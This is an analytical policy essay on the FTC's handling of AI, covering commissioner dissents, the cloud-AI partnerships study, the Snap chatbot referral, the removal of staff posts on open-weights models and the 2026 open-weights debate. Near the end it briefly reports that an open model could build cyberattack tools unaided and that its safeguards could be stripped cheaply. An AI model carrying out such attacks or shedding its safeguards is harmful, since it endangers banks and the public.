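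Ferguson sounded much like Khan on enforcing existing law, but there was disagreement over what that law covers. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2024) objected that staff had relied on a 2024 joint statement by enforcement agencies. The joint statement cited a case that treated discrimination as an unfair practice under Section 5 because of its unequal effects, without proof of intent. She thought Section 5 did not cover this, and pointed to a Texas federal court that had rejected a similar reading of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's powers. Khan insisted that AI has no exemption from existing law, but if Holyoak is right, the FTC could not use Section 5 against an algorithm merely because its results differ by race.

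Holyoak also accused the majority of regulating through guidance. Staff had written a long list of things companies "should" do, and some of those companies were already under FTC orders or investigation. They had good reason to comply even where no law required it, particularly since the preface was written by the director of the Bureau of Consumer Protection, who can decide which cases to bring. This is a strong criticism, and the FTC could have met it by addressing the recommendations to Congress. Venable also noted that many of the recommendations went beyond existing law.

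She was less convincing when she warned that vague terms such as "harmful" AI could lead platforms to suppress controversial speech. Staff had written that they did not endorse moderation based on political views, and she could only speculate about how companies would react. The Disruptive Competition Project's *Digging Deeper into the FTC Report on Social Media Practices*, an industry critique, accepted that some of the suggested reforms would benefit consumers and businesses.

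### The AI partnerships study

In January 2024 the FTC sent 6(b) orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to study three partnerships in which a large cloud provider backed an AI developer: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. The partnerships involved more than $20 billion of investment in total. The FTC published the resulting report on January 17, 2025, and presented it as the findings of its Office of Technology, so criticism of the report applies to the Office.

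Staff described rights to share in the developers' revenue, exclusivity terms, and exchanges of computing resources, personnel and intellectual property. In the final section, "areas to watch," they said the deals might limit other firms' access to computing power and engineers and make it costlier for developers to change cloud providers. White & Case's *Eyes on AI* summarizes these findings.

Both Republican commissioners voted to publish the report and dissented only from its final section, "areas to watch." Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, said the public deserved to know how the partnerships worked. But he argued that a quick study of five companies could not support broad conclusions, and that readers should skip the final section or treat it "with tremendous skepticism." Staff had already admitted that they had not analyzed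 the effect on competition. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs thought the staff's caveats limited the report's value as a basis for enforcement.

Ferguson was right that the section was speculative, but staff had labeled it that way. A study of a young market can reasonably end with a list of things that might go wrong. In his own statement, he forecast that AI might be the most significant challenge yet to the dominance of the big technology firms. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, even suggested that the FTC might also look at whether contracts between cloud providers and AI developers contained terms that would restrict users' speech.

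The disagreement was therefore small. Less than two weeks later, Holyoak told a competition law conference that the report covered important topics and that its analysis advanced knowledge of the market. No enforcement action against the partnerships is publicly known to have followed.

### Surveillance pricing

In July 2024, the Commission voted 5-0 to order eight companies to explain how they help businesses set individual prices (FTC, 2024). The companies were intermediaries that claimed to use AI and other technology, along with personal data such as location, credit history or shopping history, to sort consumers into groups and set targeted prices. The agency asked how these products worked and what data they used, according to Hunton.

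Ferguson and Holyoak both disliked the study's name. Ferguson called "surveillance pricing" question-begging because it implied wrongdoing before the FTC had found any, and Holyoak asked for neutral terms. They had a point, since insurers and lenders have always set prices using personal details, as Ferguson noted. Holyoak also worried that a new study would delay an overdue one on pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that run prescription drug plans. Ferguson did not share this concern, and he made a good case for studying a market early. "Technology moves faster than government," he argued, so the FTC had to look at the practice while it was new, or catch up if it was already widespread.

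Ferguson changed his tone in January 2025, when the majority published "research summaries" of what staff had learned so far. In a dissent that Holyoak joined, he complained that the FTC was releasing first impressions from a couple of months of document production, with hypothetical examples instead of solid findings. He wrote that this was unprecedented in a 6(b) study, and that companies might cooperate less if they expected the agency to publish damaging fragments before they had finished responding. He accused the Democrats of rushing to meet a "nakedly political deadline" before Trump took office.

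FTC staff compared the summaries to draft chapters and beta versions of software, and acknowledged that much work remained. The comparison is weak because a software company does not collect its material by legal compulsion. The law allows the FTC to publish, from time to time, portions of what it gathers, so releasing unfinished summaries was poor practice but probably not unlawful. The summaries also do not show how often companies set individual prices or how much consumers lose, because staff had not yet established either.

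Ferguson's later conduct suggests that his complaint really was about timing. As chairman, he rescinded some of the outgoing majority's requests for information. He later explained that he did this "not because of their substance" but because of how the majority had issued them. He has since proposed disclosure rules for personalized pricing.

### The Snap referral

On January 16, 2025, four days before the change of administration, the FTC announced that it had referred a complaint against Snap to the Justice Department. The complaint concerned Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, which the FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025) said posed "risks and harms" to young users. The investigation grew out of a check on whether Snap was obeying a 2014 settlement. The FTC must go through the Justice Department when it seeks civil penalties or when a company has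 violated a settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Refers Snap Case Over AI Chatbot to Justice Department* (2025).

The FTC's three Democrats voted at a closed meeting to refer the complaint against Snap's AI chatbot to the Justice Department. They also voted to announce the referral, and the FTC recorded Ferguson and Holyoak as absent. In *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson In the Matter of Snap, Inc*, Ferguson (2025) wrote that the complaint misread Section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment. He promised a detailed explanation if the Justice Department filed it. Snap said the complaint rested on inaccuracies and identified no tangible harm, according to PYMNTS's *Divided FTC Refers Complaint Against Snap's AI Chatbot to Justice Department*. The complaint is not public, so outsiders cannot judge these arguments.

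That secrecy is also the best reason to criticize the majority. The FTC does not usually reveal a referral before someone files the complaint. The Democrats said that announcing this one was in the public interest but did not explain why. Snap had to answer a public accusation of harming young people when the evidence was not public.

The two Republicans also criticized the meeting. Ferguson said that at least one matter on the agenda had reached commissioners less than a week before the vote, though he did not say which. Holyoak said commissioners had voted on more than thirty matters since January 1, and she doubted they had had enough time to consider them. That total overstates the rush, because it included eight final consent orders that had already been through public comment. It also included a settlement that she and Ferguson had supported, with accessiBe over claims for an AI product.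 However, a new, contested case about a chatbot needed more time than those matters did.

The Justice Department does not appear to have filed the complaint. In May 2026 the FTC's page for the case listed only the majority's statement and Ferguson's.

### The review of old investigations and the new ones

The AI Action Plan told the FTC to review its orders. It also told the agency to review every investigation begun under the Biden administration and make sure that none advanced "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation." That clearly included the OpenAI investigation. Mintz quoted one critic who expected any company with a lawyer to argue that being under investigation impeded innovation. The only known result of the review of orders and investigations is that the FTC canceled the Rytr order. The FTC may also have dropped investigations, but outsiders would not necessarily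 find out.

Ferguson's Commission has opened AI inquiries of its own. In September 2025 it voted 3-0 to send 6(b) orders to seven companies that offer companion chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and Snap. Meador cited press reports that chatbots had engaged in sexual role-play with underage users and that Meta's internal guidance had allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. He also mentioned a teenager's suicide. Holyoak wrote about the study in *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak Regarding Issuance of Section 6(b) Orders*. The study was close to what she had called for in 2024, when she urged the agency to gather information about children and AI.

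The study covered nearly the same subject as the Snap complaint. Ferguson could support it and still think the complaint was legally wrong, because a study involves no accusation. But the vote for the study makes it difficult to dismiss the earlier concern about chatbots and young people as partisan.

The Commission has also moved closer to addressing the content of AI systems' answers. It lists a proposed policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems among its recent documents. Cruz had denied that the Commission had authority over such content, and Kovacevich had doubted it.

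## The open-weights post and the removal of staff writing on AI

On July 10, 2024, staff in the Office of Technology published "On Open-Weights Foundation Models" on the FTC's Technology Blog. A foundation model is a large AI model that developers can adapt to many uses. Its weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. The post was mostly favorable to open models and accused no company of breaking the law. It drew little controversy until the FTC removed it in 2025.

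### The case for open weights

The FTC preferred "open-weights" to "open source" because "open source" has a settled meaning for software, and many AI models do not meet it. Open-source software comes with its code, so programmers can study, change and rebuild it. A company that releases a model's weights may withhold the training data and the code used to produce them. Other people can then run and modify the model, but they cannot reproduce it from scratch. Bloomberg Government's *FTC’s Khan Backs Open AI Models in Bid to Avoid Monopolies* (2024) said that such models "disclose what an AI model picked up and was tweaked on," but weights do not come with a list of the training data.

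The staff based their argument about competition on the history of open-source software. They wrote that open weights could increase innovation, competition and consumer choice, and lower costs. A start-up that downloads a model avoids the cost of training one, which was about $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, quoted this passage in a report the same month but was more doubtful. According to NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, open weights could make the market for AI applications more competitive but were "unlikely to substantially impact the advanced foundation model industry," because so few organizations could afford the computing power. Meta expected to own 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, while leading universities had hundreds. The agency also warned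 that having many open models could make the industry look more competitive than it was. This is an important qualification to the post's claim, because open models make it cheaper to build AI products but don't remove the need for chips to train a rival to the best models.

The staff also said that running open models on a consumer's own device instead of a company's servers could improve "privacy, security, and auditability." That is true for someone who runs a small model on a laptop. A bank's customer benefits much less when the bank runs an open model on its own servers, because the bank still receives the data. The largest open models are also far too big for an ordinary laptop.

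The staff acknowledged that the "lowered costs and barriers" that help start-ups also help criminals, and mentioned "spam, scams, and other harmful uses." Open weights make such abuse harder to stop because the developer cannot take back a scammer's copy of the model, whereas the operator of a closed model can close the scammer's account.

### Khan's speech and the California bill

Khan made the same case on July 25 at Y Combinator, a San Francisco firm that funds and trains start-ups. Khan (2024), in *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan*, said open models could free young companies from "the arbitrary whims of closed developers and cloud gatekeepers." A supplier can suddenly raise the price a start-up pays to use a closed model. As a historical example, she cited Linux, the free operating system that runs both the New York Stock Exchange and the particle accelerators at CERN. She also said the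 Office of Technology, which was "at the helm" of the FTC's efforts to open up tech markets, employed alumni of Y Combinator start-ups.

She then warned that a company might offer an open model to attract developers and close it once they depended on it. It might also write a license that stopped users from competing with it. She added that criminals were already using AI to clone voices for fraud and to make sexual images of people, including children, without their consent.

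To support her first warning, Khan cited the FTC's lawsuit against Meta. She said Meta had let outside developers connect their apps to Facebook and later cut off those that challenged it. The comparison is imperfect because Facebook could cut off existing apps that needed access to it, but an AI developer cannot withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. It can only keep the next version closed, which would still hurt a start-up after a year or so because models go out of date quickly.

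California's legislature was then considering SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Supporters of open models feared that it would make developers responsible for what other people did with modified copies. In the week of Khan's speech, Anthropic opposed the bill as drafted, according to Transformer, an AI policy newsletter. The company wanted the state to punish bad outcomes instead of enforcing rules before any harm occurred. The newsletter also reported a poll in which 59% of California voters supported the bill and 20% opposed it.

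Khan never mentioned SB 1047. Opponents of the bill could welcome her praise for open models, but the speech does not show that she agreed with them. She discussed fraud and market power, not the catastrophes the bill addressed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

### How people received the post

The clearest response came from TechFreedom, the think tank that had criticized the FTC for scattering its AI guidance across its website. At the Commission's open meeting on August 1, TechFreedom lawyer Andy Jung said the agency was "wise to publicly celebrate, rather than stigmatize, open-weight models." In *Comments of Andy Jung at the FTC Open Commission Meeting*, Jung (2024) argued that the FTC could deal with harmful uses through its existing powers over deception and unfairness. He much preferred this to SB 1047, which he said would create a state agency to license open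 models and severely punish well-meaning entrepreneurs. His description exaggerated the bill, which also applied to closed models and did not require a license.

Jung was right that existing law covers a scammer who uses an open model, but he did not address the harder question of how it should treat the company that released the model. Less than two months later, the majority used the unfairness test against Rytr because of what its customers might do. Under the same theory, the FTC could have brought cases against developers of open models. A rule that required the seller to know, or have reason to know, about the abuse would protect most of those developers, because they usually cannot see what people do with a downloaded model. NTIA quoted academics who noted that these developers lack user logs, though they described this as a commercial disadvantage.

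Direct criticism of the post is hard to find. Ferguson and Holyoak are not known to have objected to it, nor are the trade groups that fought the Rytr order or the developers of closed models. Transformer mentioned Khan's speech neutrally and stressed that she had acknowledged the harms. Opponents had little to object to, since the post imposed no duties and the commissioners did not have to vote on it.

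Some of the FTC's critics also agreed with its argument. Andreessen Horowitz, which opposed the Rytr order, had told NTIA that open models increase competition because they do not leave AI in the hands of "gatekeeper companies." Khan used almost the same language at Y Combinator.

People did attack open models in general that July. Meta had just released Llama 3.1, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in an essay that open AI would be safer than the alternatives and that China would steal closed models anyway. Andrea Miotti, a critic quoted in Transformer, replied that Zuckerberg's answer to theft was "to just give it to them for free." Miotti was criticizing Meta, not responding to the FTC staff's post. But the post, which covered competition and scams, did not address the risk he raised, that a hostile government would obtain the models.

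### The removals

The FTC began removing Khan-era writing soon after Ferguson took over. In March 2025 it deleted more than 300 posts from its website, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI*, which drew on reporting by Wired. The deleted posts included four years of business guidance, some of it about AI and some about the agency's privacy cases against Amazon and Microsoft.

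In August the FTC removed two more posts. The Office of Technology and the FTC's advertising division had written one of them, "AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm." It urged companies to protect the public "before their tools become a future FTC case study," and listed fraud, impersonation, commercial surveillance and illegal discrimination among the dangers. The other, "Consumers Are Voicing Concerns About AI," was also by FTC technologists. In September the agency also took down the open-weights post.

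The FTC gave no reason. When Gizmodo asked for one, it got an automatic reply saying the spokesperson was away because of the government shutdown. Khan's spokesperson declined to comment.

A change of policy could explain the removal of the two posts on consumer harm, since the new leadership was more worried about burdening AI companies, but it does not explain the removal of the post on open weights. Gizmodo pointed out that the White House's AI Action Plan, published two months earlier, encouraged companies to release open models and used the phrase "open weights." The FTC therefore deleted an argument that the administration agreed with. The most likely explanation is that someone was clearing out material associated with Khan without much regard for its content, but nobody at the agency has confirmed this.

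The removals may also have broken the law. Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts* recounts that an unnamed FTC source told Wired they raised "serious compliance concerns" under the Federal Records Act, which requires agencies to preserve their records, and the Open Government Data Act, which requires them to make data public. An agency can take down a web page and still preserve the record, so whether the removals were legal under the first law depends largely on whether the FTC kept proper copies. The FTC has not said publicly whether it did. The second law applies less obviously to blog posts.

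Even if the removals were lawful, they were a poor way to disown old guidance. Under Biden, according to Common Dreams, the FTC put warning labels on earlier guidance that its leaders disagreed with. With a label, businesses can see that the agency has changed its mind and still read the old reasoning, whereas deletion leaves them to guess the agency's position, especially when the underlying law hasn't changed. Copies of at least one of the AI posts are still online elsewhere, so the main loss is an official version that people can rely on.

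### Open weights in 2026

The arguments in the deleted post became a mainstream industry position the following summer. On July 24, 2026, a group of technology companies argued in an open letter, which NVIDIA published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), that open models lower costs, strengthen competition, and let customers control their own data and avoid being tied to one supplier. They did not cite the FTC, but its staff had made most of the same points two years earlier. Microsoft led the effort, and 235 companies had signed by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

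The list of signatories complicates Khan's argument. She had hoped that open models would free start-ups from cloud gatekeepers, yet the three largest cloud providers, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, all signed. They benefit from open models because a start-up that downloads a large one usually has to rent computers to run it. NTIA noted in 2024 that open models benefit the cloud market. A start-up can move its open model to another provider, which gives it more bargaining power than a customer of a closed model, but it still needs one of the gatekeepers or a smaller competitor.

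The companies admitted that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Those are reasonable arguments against a ban, but they do not show that every model is safe to release, since an attacker can use a new capability immediately while defenders may need months to repair their systems.

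OpenAI signed the letter late, and Anthropic did not sign it. Three days after the letter, Anthropic published its own position. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned about cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments with powerful AI. He also wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Willison quotes the company as saying it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this debate, as do the cloud companies on the other side.

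Much of the American debate is now about China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "open source is not open season on American IP." Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replied that this is a trade complaint, and that anyone accusing China of dumping cheap models should have to show underpricing and injury. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported on a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones.

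The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on November 20 about American companies' use of Chinese open models. They examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. DoorDash had also signed the July letter. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the companies used the models to assist customers, write code and take inventory. The committees found that businesses chose the models because they were cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best American systems. The FTC's staff had described largely the same benefits.

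The two Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compared the trend to the spread of equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress later set up a $5 billion program to replace. They said models could be harder to remove because a company can rename one and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and some critical infrastructure. But they accept the economic case for open weights and want an American open-weight program. One of their main findings was that the United States has no open model that can compete on price and performance.

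Their evidence on misuse goes well beyond the spam and scams in the FTC's post. The House Homeland Security Committee reported that a new open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools without human help, and that removing its safeguards would cost only a few thousand dollars in computing. It also cited public reports that an attacker had used a tool powered by a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, to break into several South Korean banks. The FTC could do little about such an attack with Section 5, so the existing consumer protection law that Jung prefers looks adequate for ordinary fraud but not for attacks of this kind.

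Khan's first two warnings have held up better. The chairmen wrote that new licenses for Chinese models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. This resembles the "open-first, closed-later" strategy she described at Y Combinator, though her example was Meta.
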